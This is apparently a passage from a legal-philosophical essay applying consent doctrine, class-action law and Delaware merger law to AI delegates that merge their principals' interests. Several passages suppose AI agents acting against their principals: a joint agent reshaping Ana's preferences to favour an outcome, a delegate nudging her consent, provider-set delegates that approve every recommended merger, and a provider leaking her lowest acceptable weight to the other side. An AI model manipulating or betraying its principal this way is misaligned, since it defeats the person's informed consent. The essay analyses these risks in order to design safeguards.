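The merger itself might change Ana's preferences. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that give a person an experience she could not have imagined and change what she cares about. Her examples include having a first child and an invented case, becoming a vampire. In the invented case, your vampire friends all say they love it and would never go back, but becoming vampires may have changed what they value. Paul argues that you can't make such a choice in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and comparing how good it would be for you. You don't know what it would be like, and it is unclear whether your present or future preferences should count. She suggests choosing based partly on whether you want to discover who you would become.

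Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa replied in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that a person can rely on what others report. If most parents like her are glad they had children, that is evidence that she would be too. Paul worries that someone who decides this way no longer chooses from her own point of view. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person combine the utilities of her past, present and future selves in a weighted sum. Ana would then have to set those weights before she bargained with Ben.

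Sharing an electricity contract will not transform anyone, but ten years with an agent that settles every dispute with Ben before Ana hears of it might transform her, because she could lose the habit of fighting for the wetland. The first people to merge their interests on that scale would also be unable to ask anyone who had already done it.

A joint agent might even gain by changing Ana's preferences. With equal weights, it prefers (75, 75), which scores 75, to the larger harbour at (60, 85), which scores 72.5. If it could persuade Ana to like the larger harbour more, raising its value to her from 60 to 70, that outcome would score 77.5 and the joint agent would choose it. Ana would say she was content, and she might sincerely approve of the merger afterwards. The delegates could prevent this by making the joint agent use her utilities from the day she signed, but then it would ignore her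 when she really had changed her mind.

### Explaining a merger

The judge's questions in *Galderma* give a minimum for disclosure: what the joint agent may do, what could go wrong, and what Ana could do instead. She would need this explained in terms of her own life, such as "you keep the wetland but lose one corner", and not just as a weight. She should also know the worst plausible outcome, what the provider earns, and what she gets back if she leaves.

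Examples can show Ana how the joint agent would behave, but they are a poor way to find rare disasters. Suppose she would be horrified by 1% of its decisions. If her delegate showed her 50 simulated decisions at random, she would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the bad ones. For a 95% chance, she would have to read about 300. The delegate could instead search for the decisions she would hate most and show her those first. That would save her time, but it would work only if the delegate already understood what she hates. Simulations also leave out situations that nobody thought of.

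Ana's delegate would also be the one explaining the merger to her. If wording could move elderly patients from 12% to 30%, a delegate that talks to Ana every day could probably move her further, perhaps without meaning to mislead her. Galderma had its own lawyer to read the waiver, and Ana could similarly ask a second delegate, from a rival provider, to argue against the merger for a fee that did not depend on her answer. The rival might want her as a customer, so its advice would not be neutral either, but she would hear both cases. She could then predict what the joint agent would do in a few sample disputes. If she predicted badly, neither delegate should treat her consent as informed.

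This would be excessive for an electricity contract. It is a modest precaution before she hands over the wetland.

### Narrower authorisations

Instead of authorising mergers in general, Ana could give her delegate limited permission:

- It may merge with neighbours' delegates to buy electricity, insurance or building work.
- No joint agent may decide anything that affects the wetland.
- It must stop and ask her once the joint agent's choices have cost her a total of $300 compared with the deals she could have made alone.
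- The permission ends after a year unless she renews it.

The list of purposes would probably satisfy § 8.06(1)(b), but a listed purpose can cover transactions that Ana did not expect. If the neighbours decided to get their electricity from a turbine beside the wetland, the list would cover the purchase but not the location. The ban on touching the wetland would rule this out if the delegate noticed the connection. The ban would also leave the wetland with Ana's own delegate, so she would give up any gain from a merger with Ben on that issue.

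She has set the floor in dollars because she can check dollars against her bills. A floor of 55 in utility would depend on her delegate's estimate of her utility. She should also say whether the floor applies to the expected result or the actual one. The coin toss between (90, 40) and (40, 90) has an expected utility of 65 for her, which is above a floor of 55, but it could leave her with 40.

The $300 limit applies to the total because a joint agent could otherwise avoid asking Ana by splitting one large step into twenty small ones. If the limit were $5, she would get so many requests that she would stop reading them. Requiring fresh consent from both Ana and Ben for every large step also brings back the holdout problem, because either of them can refuse until the other pays.

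The one-year limit is a guess based on how many medical preferences change within two years. If she ignores the reminder, the permission should end, since she might simply have been busy. To reassure Ben, the yearly limit could apply only to new mergers. An existing merger would then run for an agreed term, unless she revoked it. If Congress adopted the ban on waivers in the AI AGENT Act, none of these terms would release a joint agent from its duties.

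For the wetland itself, Ana could authorise her delegate in advance only to look for and negotiate a merger. The delegate would then bring her Ben's name, the weights, the floor and the terms for leaving, and she would consent to that specific merger or refuse it. This comes close to what the New Jersey court required of Karp's clients. Some of her consent would still be uninformed, because no one can list every decision the joint agent will face. For the decisions she couldn't foresee, she would depend on the floor and on her ability to leave.

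## Class actions, which bind people who never agreed

Most of the rules described so far would require Ana's delegate to ask her before merging her interests with Ben's, but an American class action doesn't need the consent of each person it binds. A few people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, and the settlement their lawyers negotiate can bind thousands of others who never hired a lawyer or answered a letter. A provider that wanted to enrol its users in mergers by default could cite this as a precedent.

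Class actions exist mainly because many claims are too small to bring alone, such as a claim for the $3 each user would lose if a provider steered ten million users towards worse mergers. Since the members haven't consented, courts insist on other protections. Someone with the same interests must represent them, and they must usually have a chance to leave the class. Groups whose interests conflict need separate representatives, and a judge must approve any settlement.

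### Representatives on the same side

The leading case on representation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940). Some 500 landowners in one part of Chicago had supposedly agreed that no Black person could buy, rent or occupy their land. The agreement was to take effect only if the owners of 95% of the frontage signed it. One owner sued to enforce it on behalf of herself and others like her, and both sides told the court that owners of 95% had signed, though the true figure was about 54%. When the Hansberrys, a Black family, later moved onto land that had belonged to a signer, neighbours sued them. The Illinois courts refused to reconsider whether owners of 95% had signed, because they thought the earlier judgment bound everyone in the class.

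Justice Stone, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, accepted that a judgment can bind absent people if someone in court adequately represented them. But the owner in the earlier case wanted to enforce the agreement and the Hansberrys wanted to resist it, so she could not represent them. Tidmarsh (2004), in *The Story of Hansberry*, writes that relying on this neutral rule of procedure also let the Court avoid examining race directly.

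A provider would make the Illinois courts' mistake if it put every shoreline owner into one coalition. Ana and Ben might both qualify, but she wants the shore left alone and he wants to dredge it. Members of a coalition need to want the same thing from the dispute, and their delegates could check this before anyone joined.

### Silence as consent

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Phillips Petroleum Company v. Shutts* (1985), a gas producer had paid royalties late to 33,000 people, who claimed an average of $100 each in interest. Each was sent a letter with a form for leaving the case, and about 3,400 returned it. The Kansas court that heard the case also left out 1,500 people whose letters could not be delivered. Its judgment bound the remaining 28,100, nearly all of whom lived outside Kansas.

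Phillips argued that the Kansas court needed each distant owner's active agreement. The Supreme Court disagreed. As Wolfman and Morrison explain in *What the Shutts Opt-Out Right is and What it Ought to Be* (2006), the Court instead required notice, an opportunity to be heard, a chance to leave by returning a form, and adequate representation throughout. It treated staying in as a kind of implied consent but limited the ruling to claims wholly or mainly for money.

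The usual justification for the right to leave a class action is that everyone should have her own day in court. *Due Process, Class Action Opt Outs, and the Right Not to Sue* objects that this makes almost no sense for small claims, since someone who leaves with a $100 claim will probably never sue. Wolfman and Morrison instead base the right on property, arguing that a legal claim belongs to its holder, so she should control what happens to it. Cottreau (1998) adds that the right can't guarantee a fair settlement, but it lets people with a lot at stake avoid lawyers who may not serve them well.

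Ana has a lot at stake, and she can act alone because her own delegate can still get her the contract worth 55. A right to leave would therefore be worth more to her than to someone with a $100 claim.

Few class members use their right to opt out. Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller found in *The Role of Opt-Outs and Objectors in Class Action Litigation* (2004) that, on average, less than 1% of class members opted out and about 1% objected to the settlement. The 10% who opted out in *Shutts* were unusual. Many class members also don't collect the money. The Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) examined consumer settlements that paid only those who filed a claim. The median claims rate was 9%, and the average weighted by the number of people notified in each case was 4%.

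People who leave money unclaimed have probably not studied the settlement, and may never have opened the letter, so their silence is poor evidence that they approve of it. If a provider enrolled five hundred neighbours in a coalition and five left, that would match the usual opt-out rate, but the provider would have learned almost nothing about whether the other 495 approved.

A delegate reads every notice and can return a form with almost no effort. If Ana's delegate compared the coalition with her alternatives and kept her in because it judged that staying was better for her, that would be some evidence that she benefits, but it wouldn't show that she had agreed. Her staying in wouldn't even be evidence that she benefits if the provider that ran the coalition had also set her delegate to stay in.

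### People who were ill and people who might fall ill

Members of a class who agree about the defendant can still disagree about how to divide the money. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997) concerned asbestos, which can cause disease up to 40 years after exposure. Several hundred thousand people had already sued, and millions more had been exposed. Twenty former manufacturers wanted to settle with everyone who had not yet sued.

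The companies approached lawyers who already had thousands of clients with pending cases, and indicated they would resist settling those cases without some protection against future claims. The lawyers then negotiated on behalf of future claimants, who had never hired them. They also obtained separate settlements for their existing clients, including one of more than $200 million. The two sides filed the new lawsuit, the companies' answer and the finished settlement all on 15 January 1993.

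Under the settlement, most people with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, would get between $20,000 and $200,000. Objectors pointed out that the average in California was about $420,000. The settlement limited how many claims the companies would pay each year for each disease and didn't adjust payments for inflation. Healthy people who had been exposed would get nothing unless they fell ill. Only a few class members a year could then refuse the payment and sue, but the companies could withdraw after ten years.

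People who were already ill wanted generous payments at once. Those still healthy needed money that would last, payments that kept up with prices, and medical criteria that could change with the science. At 3% inflation, $200,000 paid after 30 years would buy only what about $82,000 bought at the start. A lawyer for the healthy group alone might have accepted lower early payments in return for an inflation adjustment. But the healthy group had no lawyer of its own, because the nine lead plaintiffs, some ill and some healthy, each represented the whole class.

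The trial judge saw no conflict. He reasoned that any member might develop any of the diseases, so all of them wanted good terms for every disease. This is roughly true of a healthy person who doesn't know what will happen to her, but not of someone who already has mesothelioma and needs the money this year.

Justice Ginsburg wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court majority that the settlement offered "no structural assurance of fair and adequate representation" to the different groups. A judge's belief that the terms were fair could not make up for the lack of that assurance. If a class can exist only to settle, its lawyers can't threaten a trial to get a better offer, and the judge hears about the bargain mainly from people who want it approved.

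The Court also doubted that notice could work for people who didn't know they had been exposed or couldn't foresee what they might need. According to his wife, Casimir Balonis was exposed to asbestos in the late 1940s and learned he had mesothelioma in May 1994, after the three-month period for leaving the class had ended. The couple sued anyway and faced a contempt charge. Balonis died in October 1996.

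Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, thought the majority underrated the need for a settlement. Legal and other transaction costs took 61 cents of every dollar spent on asbestos litigation. The settlement would pay perhaps 100,000 people an estimated $1.3 billion in its first ten years. It also offered healthy members advantages, such as a further payment if someone with a milder disease later developed cancer. An inflation adjustment might matter little if most members were already old. Breyer quoted Judge Jack Weinstein's warning that conflicts multiply as a court creates more subgroups, which makes settlement harder.

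Healthy members needed their own representative to make choices such as whether to give up an inflation adjustment for a further payment, even though Breyer may have been right about the value of the terms.

### Lawyers with a reason to settle

In *Ortiz v. Fibreboard Corp.* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected another asbestos settlement, worth $1.535 billion, which no class member could leave. Some of the class's lawyers had also settled 45,000 claims against Fibreboard for other clients. Those clients would be paid in full only if the class settlement succeeded or Fibreboard won a dispute with its insurers. The lawyers therefore had reason to accept any class settlement that a judge might approve, even if they could have got a better one.

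Justice Souter required separate lawyers for present and future claimants, and he found a further conflict over insurance. Fibreboard's most valuable policy had expired in 1959, so people exposed before then had stronger claims to the money than people exposed later. He accepted that a court must stop dividing a class at some point, but did not say where.

A lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that nobody could guess what separately represented groups would have agreed to, according to the transcript of the argument. A coalition could make a better guess by rerunning its negotiations with one delegate for each group, then compare the result with the proposed terms. The result would depend on what the simulation assumed about each group's fallback, so the groups would have to check those assumptions.

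In 2016 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these rules to a settlement between Visa, Mastercard and about 12 million merchants (*In re Payment Card Interchange Fee and Merchant Discount Antitrust Litigation*). Merchants that had accepted the cards between 2004 and November 2012 would share up to $7.25 billion and could leave the settlement. Merchants that accepted the cards after that would get changes to the card networks' rules, such as permission to charge customers extra for paying by card. They would give up future claims over many of the networks' rules and could not leave, even if their businesses did not exist yet.

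The earlier merchants wanted cash and the later ones wanted better rules. The same lawyers represented both groups, so they could trade away better rules for cash, and they stood to earn about $545 million if the settlement went through. The settlement allowed merchants to add card surcharges, but several large states banned surcharges, so the permission was useless to many shops. Most of the rule changes would also expire in July 2021, so a shop that opened in 2022 would have given up its claims for nothing. The Second Circuit held that the later merchants had lacked adequate representation, and it threw out the settlement.

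A provider could recreate this problem by merging its current users' delegates and automatically adding everyone who signed up later. The current users could bargain over the weights, but later users would have to accept the weights already set.

### What the judge reviews

When the Court decided *Amchem*, Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure was a single sentence that required a judge's approval and notice to the class. Since a 2003 amendment, a judge who is asked to bind a class must hold a hearing and find the settlement "fair, reasonable, and adequate". A 2018 amendment added a list of what she must consider:

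- whether the representatives and lawyers served the class adequately;
- whether they negotiated at arm's length;
- whether the members get enough, given the costs and risks of a trial, how the money will reach them, the lawyers' fees and any side agreements;
- whether the settlement treats members equitably relative to each other.

The review of *House v. NCAA* in 2025 shows how this works. The National Collegiate Athletic Association and the largest athletic conferences had agreed to pay current and former college athletes about $2.8 billion over ten years, and to let colleges pay athletes directly. The settlement also limited team sizes, and some athletes lost their places as colleges prepared for the limits. Several objected, and in April Judge Claudia Wilken declined to approve the settlement until the parties addressed the lost places. They changed it so that colleges could exempt the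 affected athletes from the limits, and she approved it in June. No college had to take an athlete back, but without the objectors those athletes might have got nothing.

### A coalition that people join by default

Suppose a provider automatically enrols five hundred neighbouring households in a coalition, and the joint agent negotiates a $10 million fund with a port company. A hundred households already have cracked walls from the construction. The other four hundred fear that salt water will ruin their wells in twenty years.

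Even if the joint agent, unlike the lawyers in *Amchem*, counts everyone's interests by a fixed formula, someone has to choose how the formula values future harm. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a $10,000 loss in twenty years counts as about $3,800. At 1%, it counts as about $8,200. The households with cracked walls would gain from the higher rate and those with wells from the lower one, so each group would need its own delegate to negotiate the rate.

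More generally, members belong in separate subgroups when a term still open to negotiation would help some of them and substantially harm others. Delegates could find such terms by comparing how their principals ranked several drafts, but if they looked closely enough, they would find some conflict between almost any two people. Separate AI representatives would be much cheaper than separate lawyers, so a coalition could afford more subgroups than a court would allow. But fifty representatives with vetoes could still block a deal, as Weinstein warned. The coalition could require separate representation only where a group might lose more than a set amount per household. Ana, who would not sell the wetland at any price, might be a subgroup of one, and it would be simpler to leave her out unless she asked to join.

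It is less clear who would act as the judge. A class action is already before a court, whereas delegates can form a coalition without suing anyone. The provider may earn fees from the merger, and the joint agent can't impartially review its own terms. An independent AI arbitrator could estimate the result for every household, which no human judge could do for 12 million merchants, but the arbitrator would need someone to point out what the coalition had omitted. The coalition could pay a separate delegate to argue against the settlement, and let a court or regulator choose both that delegate and the arbitrator.

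With these safeguards, default membership could work well for small claims over past harm. If an electricity company had overcharged each neighbour by $40, they would all want a refund, and the coalition could disband once they got it. Someone who never read the notice would still be better off than if nobody had acted for her.

An open-ended merger of everything Ana cares about is very different. The Court in *Shutts* accepted silence as consent only for claims that were mainly about money, and the settlements in *Amchem* and *Payment Card* failed largely because they also tried to settle future claims. Default membership would also conflict with the draft AI AGENT Act, which requires express authorisation before an agent transfers its authority.

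A supporter could reply that courts do sometimes bind people about the future without letting them leave. An order to desegregate a school covers every pupil, because the school can't be desegregated for some pupils and not others. Similarly, Ben can't dredge the wetland for himself and leave it intact for Ana. But one representative can seek a desegregation order for pupils who all want it, whereas nobody could represent both Ben, who wants the harbour, and Ana, who wants the wetland untouched. The law on classes that nobody can leave is also unsettled. Klonoff (2014) found the courts in disarray over members' rights in some of these classes when money is involved, and concluded that members should at least get reasonable notice.

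If a coalition does cover future harm, a single chance to leave at the start is not enough. Balonis needed that chance after his diagnosis. A delegate could watch for a similar event, such as the first trace of salt in its principal's well, and then ask her whether to stay. The port company would probably pay less for a settlement that people could leave later, and part of that reduction would come out of the money for households with cracked walls.

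## Company mergers decided by majority vote

Like a class action, a company merger can bind people who never agreed to it, even shareholders who read the proposal and voted against it. A provider might want to merge its users' delegates on the same basis. Delaware's rules on company mergers are the most important, because most large American companies are incorporated there.

### How two companies become one

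Section 251 of the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* sets out the usual procedure. The board of each company approves a merger agreement and declares it advisable. The agreement states what each share will become, such as $120 in cash or half a share in the combined company. Shareholders get at least 20 days' notice of a meeting, and the merger goes ahead if the owners of more than half of all voting shares vote for it. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting against it.

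At least one of the companies then ceases to exist. Under § 259, the surviving or new company automatically takes over all of both companies' assets and debts. This closely resembles Dai's merger, in which a third AI takes over everything two others had. If Ben were nearly bankrupt and the joint agent took on his debts along with his assets, his creditors could collect from Ana's money. A shareholder whose company merged with a nearly bankrupt one would normally lose no more than her shares.

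The two companies vote separately, so the shareholders of a large company can't outvote those of a small one. If Ana and Ben were each a company with a single shareholder, each would have a veto, so majority rule would change nothing between them. Majority rule could matter a great deal to the five hundred neighbours who want to save the wetland, because if their coalition voted on whether to merge with the port company, the majority could bind Ana to the merger even if she voted against it.

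Providers may also merge with each other. When two banks merge, the combined bank automatically becomes trustee of every trust that either one managed, but anyone with an interest in a trust may ask a court to consider a different trustee. If Ana's provider merged with Ben's, her delegate could keep working only for her, but the same company would now run both delegates. With a similar right, she could ask for a different provider.

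### Fair value for those who refuse

A shareholder who opposes a merger can often demand appraisal, in which a court determines the fair value of her shares and the company pays her that amount in cash. Under § 262, she must send a written demand before the vote, must not vote for the merger, and must keep her shares until it takes effect. Voting against the merger does not replace the written demand. She or the company then has 120 days to ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to value the shares.

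Suppose a furniture maker has 10,000 shares and is worth $1 million by itself, or $100 a share. A competitor offers $120 a share in cash because it expects to save $300,000 by combining the two firms' warehouses. The owners of 6,000 shares vote yes. Dora, who owns 100 shares, votes no and asks a court to appraise her shares. The court must exclude any value that comes from the merger, so it awards her $10,000 instead of the $12,000 the merger would have paid her.

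If the offer had been only $90, a majority might still have accepted it, perhaps because several owners needed money quickly. Dora would then get $10,000 instead of $9,000. The company would normally also owe her interest at five percentage points above the Federal Reserve's discount rate, compounded quarterly. If the discount rate were 4%, she would receive about $10,931 after a year, though legal fees could easily use up the difference.

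It can be hard to tell which value comes from the merger. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Appraisal Litigation* (2018) calls the question highly fact-sensitive. If $50,000 of the expected savings would come from closing a loss-making shop, the furniture maker could have saved that money without the merger. A judge might then value the company at $1.05 million and award Dora $105 a share.

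If delegates merged under an appraisal rule, an outvoted principal would receive the value of her fallback and none of the gain from the merger. If Ana could have had the contract without the merger, she would be owed the equivalent of 55 points, however well everyone else did. That would leave her no worse off, provided someone could convert the 55 points into money.

### Why a few refusals don't stop a merger

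In the nineteenth century, American courts generally required every shareholder to agree to a merger. Legislatures replaced unanimity with a vote and, in return, gave dissenting shareholders the right to be paid the appraised value of their shares. Delaware required approval by two-thirds of the shares until 1967 and has since required a simple majority.

Requiring unanimity rarely works in a large group. If each of five hundred neighbours has a 99% chance of agreeing to a good merger, and they decide independently, the chance that all agree is under 1%. Some would refuse because they misunderstood the offer, and others because they hoped for a payment, like the holdout among the 154 claimants. Appraisal removes most of the reason to hold out, since refusing gets Dora only $100 a share. It also discourages the buyer from offering less than $100.

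Votes are a fairly good test of company mergers because every ordinary share usually gets the same payment. If $120 is worth more than one share, it is worth more than any other, so the owners disagree mainly about what the company is worth. Votes are less reliable when a merger affects people differently. Suppose a merger would gain 300 neighbours $1,000 each and cost another 200 $2,000 each. It would pass with 60% of the vote and leave the neighbourhood $100,000 poorer.

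This model would suit the neighbours who merge only to buy electricity. Suppose their joint agent holds a $400 deposit from each household and could get a lower price by combining with the next town's joint agent. If 350 households vote yes, the rest could take back their $400 and buy power for themselves. Giving every household a veto could let one household block the lower price for the others without protecting anyone from a serious loss.

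### When directors sell control

Shareholders vote only on mergers that their directors have negotiated, so courts also examine what the directors did. They normally start from the business judgment rule. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Match Group, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2024), this rule presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company's interests. Courts look more closely when directors are likely to have other motives.

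A sale of control is one such situation. In 1985 the financier Ronald Perelman tried to buy the cosmetics company Revlon through Pantry Pride, a supermarket company he controlled. Revlon's directors preferred the investment firm Forstmann Little, and gave it the right to buy two divisions cheaply if another bidder gained control. Forstmann in turn promised to support the price of some Revlon notes, whose holders were threatening to sue the directors. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), Delaware's highest court held that once the company was for sale, the directors had to seek the best price for its shareholders and could not sacrifice part of that price to satisfy the noteholders.

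By the same reasoning, Ana's delegate could not accept a lower weight for her in return for Ben's agreement to drop a lawsuit against the delegate's provider.

The *Revlon* duty does not normally apply when two companies with many small shareholders swap shares and nobody controls the result. In *Paramount v. QVC* (1994), the court explained that shareholders who hand control to one buyer can't sell it again, so their directors must get full value the first time. A personal delegate, like a broker, should seek good terms in any merger, but this reasoning suggests it must be most careful when the merger would give the other party control. If Ana's delegate accepted a weight below 0.2 for her, the joint agent would build the full harbour, which would amount to selling Ben control of the wetland.

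### A controller on both sides

Courts apply their strictest test, entire fairness, when a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal and gets a benefit that the other shareholders don't share. The leading case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal owned 50.5% of UOP and bought out the minority in 1978 at $21 a share. Two men who sat on both boards had prepared a study for Signal, using UOP's information, that concluded any price up to $24 would be a good investment. Paying $24 would have given the minority about $17 million more and reduced Signal's expected return only from 15.7% to 15.5%. Neither UOP's outside directors nor the minority saw the study before approving the deal.

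Under this test, the defendants must show both fair dealing and a fair price. Fair dealing covers the timing of the deal, how the parties negotiated it, what they disclosed and how they obtained approval. The court considers fair dealing and price together. If a provider that runs both delegates searched Ana's files for the lowest weight she would accept and told Ben's delegate, it would be in much the same position as Signal.

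The court in *Weinberger* suggested that a committee of independent directors could have negotiated for UOP. *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994) later held that if such a committee, or an informed majority of the minority shareholders, approved a deal, the plaintiff would have to prove it was unfair, rather than the controller having to prove it was fair. Judges would still examine the deal themselves.

Perelman's company, MacAndrews & Forbes, used both safeguards in 2011 when it offered to buy the rest of M&F Worldwide, of which it owned about 43%. As the Delaware Court of Chancery (2013) summarised the defendants' argument, the committee replaced the independent board in an ordinary merger, and the minority's vote replaced the vote of all the shareholders. The court agreed, and Delaware's highest court affirmed its decision in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014). The business judgment rule would apply if:

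- the controller made the deal conditional from the start on approval by both the committee and a majority of the minority shareholders;
- the committee was independent;
- it could choose its own advisers and refuse the deal;
- it negotiated with care;
- the minority shareholders had the information they needed;
- nobody coerced them.

*Match Group* tested these conditions. The internet company IAC held 98.2% of the votes in its dating business, Match, and separated from it in 2020. Match first paid an $850 million dividend, about $680 million of it to IAC, and the new Match took on about $1.7 billion of debt from IAC's side. Minority shareholders complained that they had received a slightly larger piece of "a much less substantial pie".

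The deal had a committee and a minority vote. One of the three committee members, Thomas McInerney, had been IAC's chief financial officer and had allegedly earned more than $55 million there. He also took the committee's last counter-offer to IAC's chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court held that every committee member must be independent, because a controller keeps its influence if people loyal to it sit on the committee. It also held that a controller needs both safeguards to avoid the fairness test in any deal that gives it a special benefit, not just a buyout. It did not decide whether the separation was unfair.

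Delaware's legislature relaxed these rules the following March with a statute called SB 21. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes it as an effort to restore predictability after decisions such as *Match*. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the statute for the state, says supporters also wanted to protect the revenue Delaware earns from its companies, some of which might have moved elsewhere.

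In the August 2026 version of the Delaware Code, § 144 still requires both safeguards when a controller takes a company private, but either one is enough for other deals. The controller can also defend any deal by showing that it was fair. The committee must have at least two members, and the board must have found all of them to be disinterested, but only a majority of the disinterested members need to approve. So one member like McInerney would no longer necessarily defeat the safeguard. The controller also does not have to promise a minority vote at the outset, as long as the deal depends on that vote when it reaches the shareholders.

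In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC*, a Clearway Energy shareholder challenged the statute before the Delaware Supreme Court. He had sued over a $117 million asset purchase involving the company's controlling shareholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Validity of DGCL Amendments*. He argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally reduced the Court of Chancery's powers and wiped out existing claims. The court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware's Revised DGCL § 144* (2026) notes that the court decided nothing else about the statute. Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide* (2022, updated June 2026) treats the new rules as current law.

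The stricter rule from *Match* suits delegates better. Suppose a provider wants to merge two groups of its own users. Three delegates built on the provider's model might share a bias towards merging, so a committee of them would be no more independent than one alone. Delegates from other companies could negotiate for each group instead, and the users could then vote on the result. The defendants in *Match* argued that large institutional investors can now protect the minority, and the court left that question open. The neighbours have no such investor among them. Delaware's example also shows a risk of relaxing the rules. A body that certifies joint agents and depends on providers' fees might weaken its standards to keep their business.

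### Deals that settle the vote in advance

A vote protects shareholders only if they can still reject the deal. In 2002 the insolvent company NCS Healthcare agreed to merge with Genesis Health Ventures. Because Genesis insisted on certainty, NCS promised to hold the vote even if its directors changed their minds, and two directors who held most of the votes promised to vote yes. Omnicare then offered $3.50 a share in cash, more than twice what the Genesis deal was worth. The NCS board withdrew its support for the Genesis deal, but the promised votes were enough to approve it.

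In *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003), Delaware's highest court held by three votes to two that the arrangement was unenforceable. The majority said NCS's directors should have kept a way out in case a better offer arrived. The dissenters replied that Genesis was the only firm bidder when NCS signed, and that it might have walked away if the deal had not been certain. Lawyers have since found ways around the decision. In *In re OPENLANE* (2011), the Court of Chancery refused to block a merger that a majority of shareholders had approved in writing the day after the company signed it.

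Ana's delegate could face the same problem. Suppose it agrees on a merger with Ben worth 70 to her, subject to her approval within a week, and then the landowner offers a merger worth 75. If the delegate can't withdraw or tell her about the better offer, her approval means little. But Ben may refuse to reveal how badly he needs deep water unless he can count on the deal. Ana could agree to pay his costs if she left for a better offer. If that took 2 points from her, she would still get 73 by switching. Section 261 of the Delaware Code permits much larger penalties, letting a merger agreement require a company that backs out to pay the premium the other side's shareholders expected. If Ana owed Ben his whole expected gain, she would probably lose more than the 5 points she gained by switching.

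Default settings could also decide a vote in advance. If 300 of the 500 neighbours used delegates that a provider had set to approve every merger it recommended, the result would be certain before anyone read the terms. The neighbours would have even less protection than NCS's minority, because the people who cast the deciding votes at NCS knew what they had promised.

### Shareholders and principals

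Dora may be fond of the furniture business, but appraisal counts only the monetary value of her 1% stake. The founder's grandson would get the same amount per share as an investment fund. Most shareholders want their shares to be worth more, and a court can estimate what the shares are worth. Some shareholders have other interests, though. For example, an investor who also owns shares in the buyer may prefer a low price.

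Ana's interest in the wetland is different. Suppose the 500 neighbours own it together, and 400 of them vote to merge with the port company. If an appraiser valued the land at $2 million, Ana would receive $4,000 for her share. Because of her promise to her father, no amount of money would make up for losing the wetland.

Shareholders who dislike a merger can often sell their shares before it happens. Ana can't sell her position as a delegate's principal, since nobody else wants an agent that runs her life according to her priorities. Shareholders can also spread their risk. An investor who divided her savings equally among a hundred companies would lose 0.2% of them if a merger cut the value of her shares in one company by a fifth. But a principal might commit her money, her home and most of her daily decisions to one joint agent.

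Delaware law makes an exception to majority vote when a merger would put more than a shareholder's investment at risk. Under § 263, a company may merge into a partnership only if every shareholder who would become a general partner approves. A general partner is usually liable for the partnership's debts with everything she owns. An open-ended merger of Ana's affairs would expose her in a similar way, so by the same reasoning it would need her own approval.

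Delaware also once required more than a simple majority to change a company's purpose. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required the holders of two-thirds of the shares to approve an ordinary company's merger into a public benefit corporation, which pursues some public good alongside profit. In 2020 the legislature lowered this to a simple majority and repealed the special appraisal right for dissenters. Supporters of majority rule could cite the 2020 amendment as evidence that a majority may change even a company's purpose, but shareholders in a listed company can still sell their shares if they dislike the new purpose.

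They could also point out that majorities already decide matters far more personal than the price of a share. A planning board might approve Ben's harbour even if Ana opposes it, but her delegate would have argued for her until the board decided. If the coalition merged with the port company against her wishes, the agent meant to represent her would help build the harbour.

Directors don't face this difficulty because they serve the company and its shareholders as a body. When 60% vote for a merger, the vote is evidence of what that body wants, and the directors are not disloyal to Dora if they carry it out. Ana's delegate serves only her, so her neighbours' votes aren't evidence of what she wants. She could still agree to majority rule on decisions where she can tolerate being outvoted. For example, she could join the coalition to share the cost of lawyers and surveys, but give it no authority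 over her own rights over the wetland. If the others then voted to settle with the port company, she could continue her objection alone.

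## Offers that leave those who refuse worse off

Ana can refuse to merge with the port company, but she could then end up worse off than if nobody had merged. Her former allies would share a budget and a joint agent with the company, while she would have to pay for her own lawyer. If she expects this, she may agree to a merger she dislikes. Her delegate would then have her consent, but it is doubtful how much that consent should count when refusing means facing a powerful coalition alone.

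### The two-tier bid for Unocal

In April 1985 Mesa Petroleum, which owned about 13% of the oil company Unocal, tried to take control of it. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Unocal Corp. v. Mesa Petroleum Co.* (1985), Mesa offered $54 a share in cash for another 37%. It planned to give the remaining shareholders securities that were supposedly also worth $54, but the court agreed with Unocal that these were junk bonds.

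Unocal's advisers thought the whole company would fetch more than $60 a share. Suppose every shareholder values a share at $60 and the junk bonds at $40. They all want the bid to fail, but anyone who refuses to sell will get the $40 in bonds if it succeeds. If everyone offers to sell, Mesa buys about 43% of each person's shares for cash and pays for the rest in bonds, an average of about $46 a share. So they might all accept $46 for shares they value at $60, because each is afraid of getting $40.

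Unocal's directors responded by offering to buy back every shareholder's stock except Mesa's, for debt with a face value of $72 per share. The court allowed them to exclude Mesa because they had investigated its bid and found it inadequate and coercive. The directors could act for all the shareholders, but people with separate delegates may have nobody who can act for all of them.

### Ten principals who would all rather not merge

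Imagine ten principals who each get 50 if nobody merges. A merger forms once six of them join. Members then get 45 and holdouts get 30. The best choice for any one principal depends on the other nine:

| Others who join | Her result if she joins | Her result if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 45 | **50** |
| 6 to 9 | **45** | 30 |

If at least six others join, she does best by joining too. Once all ten have joined, each has 45 and would fall to 30 by leaving alone, so everyone stays, even though each would have 50 if none had joined.

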